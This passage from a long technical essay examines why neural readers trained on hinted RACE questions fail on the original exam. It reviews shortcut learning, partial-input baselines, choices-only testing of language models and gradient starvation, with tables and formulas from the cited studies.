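and because $v$ is fixed, the reader ranks the options by their wording alone. This would be enough to lift it a few points above chance. Parikh and colleagues could have checked by giving each question a passage from some other question. If the scores had stayed at 27 to 29%, the passages were contributing nothing.

The 2017 word-matching baseline, which does use the passage, scored 32.2%, beating all five readers by 3 to 5 points. This is a little surprising, because the hinted exam seems ideal for training a reader to match options to words in a passage. A reader that had learned to do this in general should have scored about 32% on the original exam. These readers apparently learned something narrower, tied to the wording or the position of the closing sentence, but the results in the table aren't enough to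 tell which.

### What Parikh and colleagues concluded

Parikh and colleagues write that the models "do not exhibit any NLU" (natural language understanding) and can only learn patterns. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

There is good evidence that the networks trained on hints did not read the original exam. They did no better than a rule based only on the length of the options, and all five designs failed in the same way.

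The word "capable" makes a much broader claim, about what such networks could learn from any training set, but the experiment used one in which copying a sentence was always enough. The table contains some evidence against the broader claim, since the same networks scored 10 to 12 points above word matching when trained on the original exam. They may have picked up clues in the options or some other trick, but they learned something more general than copying a hint.

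### What the experiment left out

Parikh and colleagues also trained models on the other easy versions, but they report results on the original exam only for models trained on the hinted one. The hinted exam is an extreme case because its questions can be answered without the story. An exam with two options instead of four is also easier, but answering it still requires the story. If models trained on the two-option exam had scored about 43% on the original, the hints, rather than easy training in general, would explain the poor result of the models trained on the hinted exam. If they had fallen to 28%, the case against neural readers would be much stronger, because the models would have trained on a real reading task and still learned nothing they could use on a slightly harder one.

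The paper is also inconsistent about the training data. The introduction describes easy examples being "added" to it, which suggests that the readers trained on hinted and ordinary questions together. The results section describes separate models, and the table of results lists them as trained on the hinted exam. The 28% score would be far more damaging if the readers had also had ordinary questions to learn from. The version in the results section is more plausible, since readers trained on ordinary questions score 43%, and it's hard to see why adding hinted questions would wipe out nearly everything learned from the ordinary ones.

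The paper gives one score per reader and test, with no repeated runs. Neural readers start from random numbers, so training the same network twice gives somewhat different results. The drop on the original exam is at least 13 times its standard error for every reader, so the choice of test questions can't explain it, but the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. If some repeated runs had scored near 40%, the conclusion would change, because the networks would then sometimes learn to read from hinted exams. This seems unlikely, since five different designs all scored within 2.5 points of each other. But small differences between the readers may be due to chance, including that Mnemonic Reader was the worst with hints and the best without them, while the Stanford reader was the reverse.

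No one gave people the same training. A student who practised on exams that contain the answer would surely still do better than guessing on the original exam, but she could already read before she started. A closer comparison is someone who knows no English and has only those exams to learn it from. If that person also learned only to copy the last sentence, the models' result would be little evidence about machines in particular.

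The hinted-training experiment lacks two more controls: a training set that mixes hinted and ordinary questions, and a pretrained model. Nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of the experiment, but later researchers used the same method with other easy training sets, and their results are relevant to both missing controls.

### Mixing easy and ordinary questions

These later papers study *shortcuts*, rules that give right answers on the training data without requiring the skill the test is meant to measure. Copying the last sentence of a hinted passage is a shortcut.

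In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021), Lai, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of training questions that a shortcut could answer. They made two versions of each question from SQuAD, where a model marks its answer in the passage. In the harder version of "When did Luther graduate?", the passage includes both 1501, when Luther entered university, and 1506, when he received his master's degree, so a reader has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The shortcut version leaves out the sentence with 1501, so a reader can find the answer just by looking for a date.

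They trained BiDAF and BERT, a pretrained model from 2018, on sets in which 0 to 90% of the questions were shortcut versions, and repeated each training run five times. BiDAF's F1 on new harder questions was 69% when it trained only on harder questions and 55% when 90% of its training questions were shortcut versions. BERT scored higher overall, but its score also fell as the share of shortcut questions rose.

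So the readers' accuracy didn't collapse as long as one training question in ten required more than the shortcut. That is only about 630 questions in the training set behind the BiDAF figures. But BiDAF may have kept very little of its skill with paraphrase despite scoring 55%, because a reader that picks at random between two dates in a passage is right half the time. The 69% matters more for the claim about capability, because it shows that BiDAF, one of the five readers Parikh and colleagues tested, learned to recognise paraphrases fairly often when the training questions required it.

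Shinoda and colleagues ran a similar experiment on RACE itself, training BERT on sets of 4,000 questions with five random seeds. One of their shortcuts was to choose the option that shares the largest proportion of its words with the passage and question. They varied the share of training questions on which this rule gives a wrong answer. When the rule was always right in training, BERT did much better on test questions that the rule answers correctly than on the others. The gap closed when the rule was wrong in 90% of training questions. For another shortcut, based on the word most strongly linked to right options, the gap closed at 80%.

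These high percentages are roughly what one should expect with four options, because a rule that picks an option at random is wrong 75% of the time. If the word-sharing rule is wrong less often than that, it still carries some information about the answer, and a model trained to minimise its errors should use it. BERT stopped using the rule only when it was wrong 90% of the time, so it seems to have relied on shared words somewhat more than the training data justified. But its reliance on the rule mostly depended on how well the rule worked in training.

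The hinted exam is at the far end of this scale because its shortcut works on every training question. On the questions that Shinoda and colleagues used to expose a shortcut, following it leads to a wrong option, while the original exam only lacks the hint. The original exam is therefore an easier test, and a model with any other skill to fall back on should have shown it there.

### Answers that are always in the first sentence

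Parikh and colleagues chose RACE partly because neural readers did badly on it, which left room for improvement on easier versions. But the low scores were a drawback for the hinted-training experiment. The readers were already less than 20 points above chance, so their accuracy could not fall far. A drop is much easier to see on SQuAD, where trained readers do well.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, ran the closest thing to a repeat. They took the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage, trained three models on them and tested on the ordinary development set, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence. For comparison, they also trained each model on a random sample of the same size, a control that separates the effect of the answers' position from that of having less data. The F1 scores, in percent,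 were:

| Training questions | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87,599 | 76.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Random sample of 28,263 | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| 28,263 with the answer in the first sentence | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| The same 28,263, with a correction for position | 62.8 | 81.6 | 79.2 |

Pretraining on general text did not protect BERT and XLNet, which lost as much as BiDAF did, over 40 points compared with the random sample. BERT scored 85.8% on test questions whose answer was in the first sentence and 12.1% on the rest. It could evidently still read a sentence well enough to find an answer in it, but it had learned to look only in the first sentence. A pretrained model trained on the hinted exam might therefore well have failed too, although this is a different shortcut and BERT is an old model.

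The last row of the table is more important for judging Parikh and colleagues. Ko and colleagues kept the same one-sided questions and changed how the models learned from them. During training, they combined the model's prediction with that of a fixed second predictor, which knows only that answers are in the first sentence:

$$\hat{p}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\log p_i + g \log b_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's probability that the answer starts (or ends) at word $i$, $b_i$ is the second predictor's, and $g$ is a weight the model learns to set for each question. Training optimizes the combined prediction $\hat{p}_i$. Since $b_i$ already supplies the position, learning it again would improve that prediction little, so the model can improve mainly by learning which words answer the question. At test time, Ko and colleagues dropped the second predictor and used $p_i$ alone.

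BiDAF's score more than doubled, from 27.9 to 62.8%, not far below the 70.5% it got after training on the random sample. On questions with the answer outside the first sentence, its score rose from 4.3 to 60.8%. This is evidence against the idea that such a network can only learn the easiest pattern in its training data, because BiDAF learned something much more general from the same questions once training no longer rewarded the easy pattern. However, researchers can only use this method if they know the shortcut beforehand.

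It probably wouldn't help readers trained on the hinted exam either. A second predictor could answer every question correctly by copying the hint, which would leave the reader nothing to learn. When the pattern is only that the answer is in the first sentence, the reader still has to learn to find it there.

Ko and colleagues also shuffled the sentences in each training passage, which brought BERT's score back to 81.9% and BiDAF's to 65.2%. Shuffling would also help to identify what the models in the hinted-training experiment had learned. If they still scored 98% with the closing sentence moved to a random place in the passage, they were recognising its wording, and if they failed, they were relying on its position.

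### Training with hints on purpose

Researchers now deliberately train language models with hints and test them without hints. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, the model learns nothing from it. A hint can help some attempts succeed, but those successes are useful only if the model can later do without the hint.

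Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of this. For a solution $\tau$ to a question $q$ with hint $h$, the *hint reliance* is

$$\rho = \log \pi(\tau \mid q + h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes that solution. Reliance is near zero if the model would have been about as likely to write the solution without the hint. If $p_h$ is the model's success rate with the hint and $\rho_c$ the average reliance of its correct solutions, they prove that its success rate without the hint satisfies

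$$p \geq p_h \, e^{-\rho_c}$$

For example, if a model succeeds in half its attempts with a hint and its average reliance is 1, it must succeed in at least 18% of attempts without the hint. Reliance adds up over the words of a solution, so the guarantee becomes very weak for long solutions. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the solution, which gives a sensible rule of thumb but no longer guarantees a minimum success rate.

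They train a second model to write hints that lead to some successes with low reliance, and they reject any hint that gives away the final answer. The closing sentence of the hinted exam would fail this check. Models trained with the accepted hints did better on several mathematics benchmarks than models trained without hints or with earlier kinds of hint.

The hinted exam is unusual because a neural reader only chooses among four options. A mathematical solution has many steps, and a model may be able to reuse most of them after the hint is gone. The reader has no intermediate steps to reuse, so hint reliance here just compares its confidence in the right option with and without the hint, much like the comparison the accuracies already provide.

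Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, tested the mixture that Parikh and colleagues left out. They trained a small pretrained model on hard problems, both in their original form and with the beginning of a human-written solution added. The gains carried over to problems without this help. On recent mathematics competitions, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 48% to as much as 58%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing ability to follow instructions and to go back over its own reasoning, which lets it reach similar points in a problem with and without the hint. A neural reader has neither ability, and the experiment also differs from the hinted exam in using partial hints and a mixed training set, so it can't show which of these differences made the training useful.

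## Training with the passage scrambled or removed and testing on the original exam

In the hinted-training experiment, neural readers trained on intact stories but did badly on the original exam. Si and colleagues ran roughly the converse experiment. They damaged the training questions so that no model could learn to read from them, and their model still did fairly well on the original exam. The part of the score that survives such training can't come from reading skills the model learned from the exam's passages. This also affects the hinted-training result, because the drop from about 43% to 28% is a loss of reading only if the neural readers got their 43% by reading.

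### Six ways to spoil the training questions

Si and colleagues trained the larger version of BERT, which has 340 million parameters, on the original RACE and on six altered versions in which they shuffled or removed the words of the passage, the question or both. They left the answer options unchanged and tested every trained model on the unaltered exam.

The shuffled stamp story would still contain "Rowland", "plan" and "penny", but in random order. With both passage and question removed, the item has only its four options and a label marking Sir Rowland Hill as correct.

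Si and colleagues report accuracy separately for each half of the exam. The last two columns below are calculated from these accuracies and the number of test questions in each half.

| Training questions | Middle school | High school | All | Gain over chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.6 | 64.7 | 67.9 | 100% |
| Question shuffled | 72.7 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 94% |
| Passage shuffled | 63.2 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 78% |
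| Both shuffled | 60.6 | 55.0 | 56.6 | 74% |
| Question removed | 57.7 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 76% |
| Passage removed | 48.1 | 51.5 | 50.5 | 60% |
| Both removed | 41.9 | 45.3 | 44.3 | 45% |

BERT kept almost half of its gain over chance when trained on the answer options alone. Always picking the longest option gives only 29% accuracy, so BERT must have used better clues than length.

Removing the passages from training lowered BERT's score by 27.5 points on the middle-school questions but by only 13.2 on the high-school ones. BERT did better on the middle-school questions when trained with intact passages, as people do, but slightly better on the high-school questions when trained without them. The clues in the questions and options therefore seem to be a little stronger in the high-school exam. This may explain why the neural readers did no better on the middle-school questions, since a reader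 that relied mostly on the options would show the same pattern.

### Level with the neural readers

BERT scored 44.3% after training on the options alone. That is about the same as the 44.1% scored by the Gated-Attention Reader, the best of the five neural readers, which had trained on complete questions. The neural readers' whole margin over chance could therefore have come from the options. If so, the readers trained on hints had lost (or never acquired) the ability to spot likely options, and the experiment provides little evidence about reading either way.

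That conclusion would be too strong, for three reasons. BERT is a much larger, pretrained model, so it may pick up clues in the wording that the neural readers would miss. Parikh and colleagues don't report training any of the five on options alone, although the experiment would have been easy to run. The Stanford reader also made some use of the passage, since it did much better when the bare answer replaced it.

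The 44.3% may also slightly overstate what a model can score from the options alone, because BERT's test input included the passage and question. *STARC* (Berzak, Malmaud and Levy, 2020) removed the same parts from both training and test questions. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 82.9% on complete RACE questions, 60.8% without the question, 47.1% without the passage and 40.0% with the options alone. The last two scores are 3 to 4 points below BERT's, although RoBERTa is the stronger model. Perhaps BERT gained a few points from text it had never trained on. If 40% is the fairer estimate, the neural readers scored 2 to 4 points above it.

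Berzak and colleagues also wrote a new exam, OneStopQA, with options of similar length and wrong answers that sound plausible to someone who hasn't read the passage. They trained the Stanford reader on RACE and tested it on both exams. It scored 42.8% on RACE and 30.2% on OneStopQA, while RoBERTa scored 82.9% and 85.6%. The Stanford reader's drop would be expected if much of its RACE score came from the habits of RACE's question writers. However, the score for simple word matching also fell, from 33.9% to 26.7%, so the reader may instead have lost a crude way of using the passage. Either way, little of what it learned from RACE helped on OneStopQA, even though the new exam was no harder for RoBERTa.

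### BERT could already read word order

Si and colleagues conclude that BERT mainly learns which keywords go with right answers and doesn't need correct syntax. The shuffled training questions are weak evidence for this, because BERT had already been pretrained on huge amounts of normally ordered text. The shuffled questions may have taught BERT only that the task is to pick the option that fits the passage. BERT could then use what it had learned about word order in pretraining on the intact test passages. A neural reader without such pretraining would have been a better subject.

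To find out whether word order matters, one has to shuffle the test. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, did this with ten collections of questions, including RACE. They trained BERT on ordinary questions and removed one feature at a time from the development set. Some of their accuracies on RACE were:

| What BERT received in the test | Accuracy (%) |
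|---|---|
| Complete question and passage | 68.8 |
| Sentences in random order | 66.8 |
| Passage without function words such as "the" and "of" | 62.0 |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 59.7 |
| Question reduced to "who", "what", "how" and so on | 56.7 |
| Only the sentences most similar to the question | 52.1 |
| All words of the passage shuffled | 51.7 |
| Passage without content words | 43.2 |
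| Options alone | 34.9 |

Shuffling the whole passage lowered BERT's score by 17 points. Part of that drop may have occurred because the shuffled text was unfamiliar, so Sugawara and colleagues also trained a model on shuffled passages, and it scored 54.7% when tested on them. Word order therefore accounted for about 14 points of BERT's score, or a third of its gain over chance. That share is too large to say that BERT doesn't need syntax, but the other two thirds of the gain didn't depend on the order of the words in the passage.

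Removing words such as "not", "every" and "if" lowered BERT's score by only about one point, and removing pronouns lowered it by half a point. These small drops don't show that BERT ignored the words, because few questions may depend on them, and the options may give the answer away in those that do. Sugawara and colleagues draw conclusions about the exam, not the model. If a model can answer a question without some feature, the question doesn't require that feature, but a model's failure doesn't show that the feature is required, because another model might succeed.

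Shuffled text can still carry meaning. Sugawara and colleagues took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly and checked whether a person could still find support for the answer in the shuffled passage. When the words were shuffled within each sentence, a person could do so for 75% of the questions, and BERT got 85% right. A reader can still work out a sentence like "Plan good a had and himself to said he." When the words were shuffled across the whole passage, a person could find support for only 30% of the answers, but BERT still got 75% right, so it often chose the right option when the text no longer gave a person any reason to. With only 20 questions, each figure could easily be off by ten points, but a gap of 45 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

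### Question-only and passage-only tests of older networks

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, had already run such tests on networks from the neural readers' generation, though not on RACE. To make the question useless, they paired each passage with a random question. To make the passage useless, they replaced it with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. They then trained on the result. The Gated-Attention Reader's accuracies, in percent, were:

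| Collection (fill in the missing word or name) | Everything | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN news stories | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What, pairs of news stories | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's books, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's books, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |

On the CNN stories, having both parts was worth almost 40 points more than having the better one alone. On Who-did-What it was worth 15. The network is the same in both cases, so how much it depends on combining passage and question is largely a matter of the data. This is more evidence against Parikh and colleagues' broad claim about what such networks can learn. (Combining the two parts may still mean no more than matching words between them.)

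When asked to supply a verb missing from a sentence in a children's book, a different network even did better with the question alone (55.7%) than with both the question and the story (52.5%). Kaushik and Lipton recommend that anyone who publishes a new dataset also publish question-only and passage-only scores, which RACE did not include.

Even a poor question-only or passage-only score doesn't prove that a dataset is sound. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, using a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that only the two words together identified the right answer. A model that sees both sentences can then get every answer right without understanding either, even though a model that sees only one can't use the code.

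Something similar happens in real data. In the original collection, BERT scored 70.1% when given only the second sentence and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the first sentence, a word that usually doesn't help a person.

The hinted exam has the same kind of flaw. A model needs both the passage's closing sentence and the options to copy the answer, so a test without the passage would not have revealed the shortcut.

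### Does a model use a clue just because it is there?

If a model can answer the questions without the passage, the exam must contain other clues to the answers, but a model trained on both passage and question may not use them. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models do in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took models trained on complete items and replaced one part of each item with the same part of another, so that the passage and question no longer belonged together. A model that uses both parts should then change its answer to "no answer".

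On SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD in which some questions can't be answered from the passage, pretrained models changed their answer at least 97% of the time, even though models trained on only part of the input did far better than always giving the most common answer. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, pretrained models changed their answer only 47 to 82% of the time. So the presence of clues in part of the input was a poor guide to whether models relied on them.

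Elazar and colleagues point out that a model that only looks for shared words would also pass, because a random passage rarely shares many words with the question. Passing therefore shows that a model uses the passage, though its use may be shallow. The test also needs a "no answer" choice, which RACE doesn't have.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) searched six collections of multiple-choice commonsense questions for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but have different answers. For example, with the options "the sun" and "the rain", the answer to one question is the sun and the answer to the other is the rain. A model that uses only the options will get one question in each pair wrong, so it can't beat chance.

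Balepur and Rudinger ranked 12 large language models on the original questions and again on 820 questions built this way. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. They conclude that the better models didn't rank higher because of clues in the answer options. The comparison doesn't show how much of each model's score came from those clues, since clues that helped all 12 models about equally wouldn't change the ranking.

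### Is guessing from general knowledge cheating?

Someone who knows some postal history would answer the stamp question with Sir Rowland Hill without reading about Alice Brown, and it would be odd to count this as a failure of understanding. People use what they know when they read, and a model that does the same isn't necessarily exploiting a flaw.

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, interpret success without the passage in this way. They fine-tuned a pretrained model without passages on RACE++, which adds college-level questions to RACE. The model scored 59.1%, compared with 86.8% for a model with passages. One question it could answer without the passage is about a charity, where "sick children" is the obvious choice.

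The researchers then tested the model on other exams, again without the passages. It scored 52.8% on a test of everyday reasoning and 38.0% on a test of logic, where chance is 25% on both, so it had learned more than the quirks of the people who wrote RACE's questions. When asked which side a speaker took in a debate, it scored exactly 50%, as expected without the speech.

Still, general knowledge is probably not the whole explanation. Berzak and colleagues asked people to answer RACE questions without the passage, and they got about 39% right, against RoBERTa's 47%. Both guessed correctly on 18% of the questions. If the two sets of correct guesses were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

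$$0.39 \times 0.47 \approx 0.18$$

The same calculation for OneStopQA gives 12%, which is also the overlap Berzak and colleagues found. If people and RoBERTa were guessing from the same general knowledge, they should have answered the same questions correctly more often. Berzak and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had picked up regularities in the training questions that people can't see when they look at one question at a time.

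Testers can allow for guessing, whatever its source, by measuring how much the passage improves accuracy. Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, subtract accuracy without the text from accuracy with it and call the difference *text informativity*. In the German language lessons they studied, which were based on news stories, items were easy to guess mainly because they concerned widely known facts. Items about the text itself, such as "What does the text say about ...?", were harder to guess.

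On RACE, by this measure, the passage raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 36 points (from 47% to 83%) and the crowd workers' by about 36 (from 39% to 75%). RoBERTa's advantage over them was therefore almost entirely in guessing answers without the passage. Nobody has published the gain for the five neural readers, but they scored 44% with the passage, so it can't be more than about 19 points unless they would score below chance (25%) without it.

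### Recent models without the question

Many of the multiple-choice exams now given to large language models test knowledge and have no passage, so researchers hide the question instead and show only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four models this way on three exams in *Artifacts or Abduction*, giving each model a few solved examples first. In 11 of the 12 model-exam combinations, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most frequent answer letter, by as much as 33 points.

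To test whether the models had memorised the answers, Balepur and colleagues showed them the question with four identical or empty options and asked for the correct letter. The models did no better than the simple rule, apart from one marginal case. When the models judged each option separately on ARC (school science) and MMLU (school and professional subjects), they did worse than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing options. The researchers also had the models write a question to fit the options and then answer it. In 43 cases where one model wrote an answerable question and chose the right option, 42% of its questions had the same meaning as the hidden one.

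A model can do better still if it trains on the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model this way. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. A language model wrote many of the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect this made the right ones easier to pick out. The same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without the training, so a model that can learn such clues doesn't necessarily use them when it simply takes the exam.

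Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives some idea of how they guess. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on three exams, and all the models scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Some of the reasoning in a sample of 180 written solutions was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the missing question. On ARC, the questions they inferred matched the real ones 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% of the time when they answered incorrectly.

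A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer, although these solutions passed three standard checks. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some of the questions were in the models' training data. But if the reasoning is even roughly accurate, a high score from the options alone comes from both tricks and real ability, and the score doesn't show how much comes from each.

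*BenchMarker* (2026), a set of tools for finding faulty exam questions, has language models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. If a model chooses the right option but guesses the wrong question, *BenchMarker* marks the item as having a shortcut. For instance, when "soda can" is the right answer and the other options are styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine, a model may choose the can because it is the only drink, which would count against the exam, or because it has worked out that the question is about recycling, which would not.

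## Why training on hints teaches only the hint

After training on passages with hints, the five neural readers scored 27 to 29% on the original exam, even though every passage still contained the whole story. Parikh and colleagues saw this as a limit on what such networks can learn. Research on how networks train offers another explanation. A network learns from its errors, and once it finds a rule that answers every training question, it has almost no errors left to learn from.

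### How the training signal shrinks

Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For multiple-choice questions, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability $p_c$ that the network gives to the correct option:

$$L = -\log p_c$$

The network computes its probabilities from the option scores $s_k$ with softmax. The gradient of the loss, which tells the optimisation procedure how to change each score, then has a simple form:

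$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c} = p_c - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k \ \text{ for each wrong option } k$$

On the stamp question, an untrained network gives Sir Rowland Hill a probability of about 0.25, so the gradient on his score is 0.75 in size. Suppose the network then learns to copy the name from the closing sentence, and this raises the probability to 0.98. The gradient is now 0.02, almost forty times smaller. (These probabilities are illustrative. Parikh and colleagues don't report how the readers' probabilities changed during training.)

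The loss affects the rest of the network only through these scores. For any parameter $\theta$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k}\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial \theta}$$

The gradients on the wrong options shrink along with the gradient on Hill, so every parameter gets a much weaker signal, including those that could have learned to connect "he" with Hill, or "had a good plan" with "thought of".

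Every question in the hinted exam has the hint, so the gradient shrinks on all of them. If one question in ten had no hint, the network would still be guessing on those, and their gradients would stay near 0.75. Averaged over the whole training set, they would contribute 0.075 and the hinted questions 0.018, so about four fifths of the remaining gradient would come from questions that require reading.

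The weak signal favours copying over reading. A network that gives Hill a probability of 0.98 can reach 0.99 by putting slightly more attention on the closing sentence, which is a much smaller change than learning to resolve pronouns. Copying probably also has the advantage early in training, when the signal is strong. Every question pushes the network towards copying in much the same way, while knowing that a "plan" can be an "idea" helps with only a few questions.

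### Bright dogs and dark cats

A close parallel to the hinted exam comes from image recognition. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) brightened every dog and darkened every cat in a set of photographs, then trained a standard network to tell the animals apart. The whiskers and outlines were still in the training pictures, just as the stories were still in the hinted passages. The network got 100% of new altered photographs right but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, where guessing would get about half.

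Such networks can learn to recognise cats. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports 95% accuracy for a network of the same general kind trained on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues named the effect *gradient starvation* and proved a version of it for a small network with two classes. One clue occurs in every item of a class, and another, equally reliable clue occurs in only a fraction $\lambda$ of them. If $P_1$ is the network's confidence in the right class when it sees only the common clue, and $P_2$ its confidence when it sees only the rare one, then at the end of training

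$$\log\frac{P_2}{1-P_2} \;\leq\; \lambda \,\log\frac{P_1}{1-P_1}$$

If a rare clue appears in 1% of items and $P_1$ is 99.99%, then $P_2$ is at most 52%, barely better than chance. In the hinted exam, the hint is the common clue and any particular paraphrase is a rare one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the data are very easy to separate, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

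*Gradient Starvation* proves that in very wide networks, when two clues interact, making one stronger reduces what the network learns from the other. It also discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit the book by learning chess or by following the arrows, and once it follows the arrows, it has no errors left to correct. In a simple two-dimensional example, neither longer training nor a different optimiser made the network use the neglected clue.

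Changing the loss to penalise large output scores did help. The penalty stops the network from becoming so confident that the training signal disappears. The researchers tried it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the right class in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the penalty, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The network trained with the penalty learned the shapes as well as the colours. The researchers used the test condition to tune the penalty, which inflates the result. Nobody seems to have tried this on the hinted exam. The penalty might help less there, because the hint is always right in training, whereas the colour was sometimes wrong.

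### Simple rules come first

Networks also tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) compared networks during training with a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs. Early in training, the linear classifier accounted for most of what the network got right. On one image task, it explained 80% of the network's performance at the end of this phase, while a random classifier of equal accuracy explained 31%. The networks later learned more complicated rules but kept the simple one. In these tasks, mostly image tasks with two classes, the simple rule still left errors for the network to reduce, whereas a network that copies hints has no such errors.

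For reading comprehension, the best evidence on the order of learning is a 2021 study by Lai and colleagues (not the group that compiled RACE). They made two sets of paired questions from SQuAD, rewording text by machine-translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English. In one set, which includes the question about Luther's graduation, they reworded the question so that it shared few words with the answer sentence. The shortcut version in each pair leaves out sentences containing other names, dates or places of the kind asked for.

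In the other set, Lai and colleagues reworded the answer sentence. The harder version contains only the reworded sentence, and the shortcut version contains the original too. This is more like the hinted exam, because a model could learn to recognise paraphrases from the shortcut version but can answer the questions without doing so. They checked 80 questions by hand and could answer 76. Of the 36 answerable questions in the harder version, 30 required recognising a paraphrase, so the contrast between the versions is good but not perfect.

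They first trained BERT on each version separately. In the set with reworded questions, it reached an F1 of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps (adjustments of the parameters) with the shortcut version and 350 with the harder one. They also blocked some of the units in BERT's last layer, which limits how much information reaches the answer. BERT needed 96 units to reach 91% on the shortcut version and 384 on the harder one. With 48 units, it could find the Portuguese name of the Brazilian president's home when the passage named only one place. When the passage also mentioned the Monumental Axis, BERT chose the Axis until it had all its units. The rest of the network stayed at full size, so these figures don't show how large a network has to be to learn paraphrase.

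Lai and colleagues then trained BiDAF on mixtures of shortcut questions and harder ones. Its scores on shortcut questions rose quickly in the first 300 steps, well ahead of its scores on the harder questions. When only 10% of the training questions had a shortcut, the gap peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as BiDAF improved on the harder questions. When 90% had one, BiDAF stayed at about 85% on shortcut questions, and its score on harder ones hardly changed over the next 800 steps. Lai and colleagues suggest that the few questions it still got wrong were not enough to make it learn anything else.

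Some of BiDAF's drop from 69 to 55% on harder questions might have come from having fewer of them to train on, rather than from the shortcut questions. The training set stayed the same size, so raising the share of shortcut questions from 0 to 90% removed nine tenths of the harder ones, leaving about 630. Training on those alone would show how much harm the shortcut questions did.

Every question in the hinted exam can be answered with a shortcut, and Lai and colleagues didn't test training data made up entirely of such questions. BiDAF learned to match paraphrases when none of its training questions had a shortcut, but it scored only 28% on the original exam after training on the hinted one.

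### Which shortcut a model learns

A training set can contain several shortcuts. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa only on questions that could be answered correctly with any of the shortcuts under study, then tested them on questions where only one shortcut works. On SQuAD, both models relied more on looking for the answer in the first sentence than on matching words or looking for a name or date of the right type. On RACE, they ended up relying more on the word "and", which is unusually common in correct options, than on choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage and question.

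Early in training, the order on RACE was reversed. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that these pretrained networks may be able to compare words from the start, while the link between "and" and right answers becomes apparent only after hundreds of steps. So the rule a model learns first may not be the one it ends up relying on most.

To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, they estimated a *description length*, the number of bits needed to communicate the right answers to someone who has the questions and the same learning procedure. They divided the training set into $S$ portions, $B_1$ to $B_S$. A model trained on all the earlier portions predicts the answers in the next one, and each answer costs more bits the lower the probability the model gave it:

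$$\text{description length} = \sum_{i=1}^{S}\;\sum_{n \in B_i} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i(y_n \mid x_n)}$$

Here $x_n$ is a question with its passage, $y_n$ is the right answer, and $q_i$ is the probability from the model trained on the portions before $B_i$. For the first portion, $q_1$ is the probability from blind guessing. Guessing among four options takes 2 bits per question, or 6,000 bits for all 3,000 RACE questions. BERT needed about 520 bits when only the "and" shortcut worked and 4,160 when only word overlap did. RoBERTa needed 410 and 3,550. Description length doesn't always predict which shortcut a model relies on. On SQuAD, RoBERTa's description length was shorter for word matching than for the position of the answer, but the model relied more on position.

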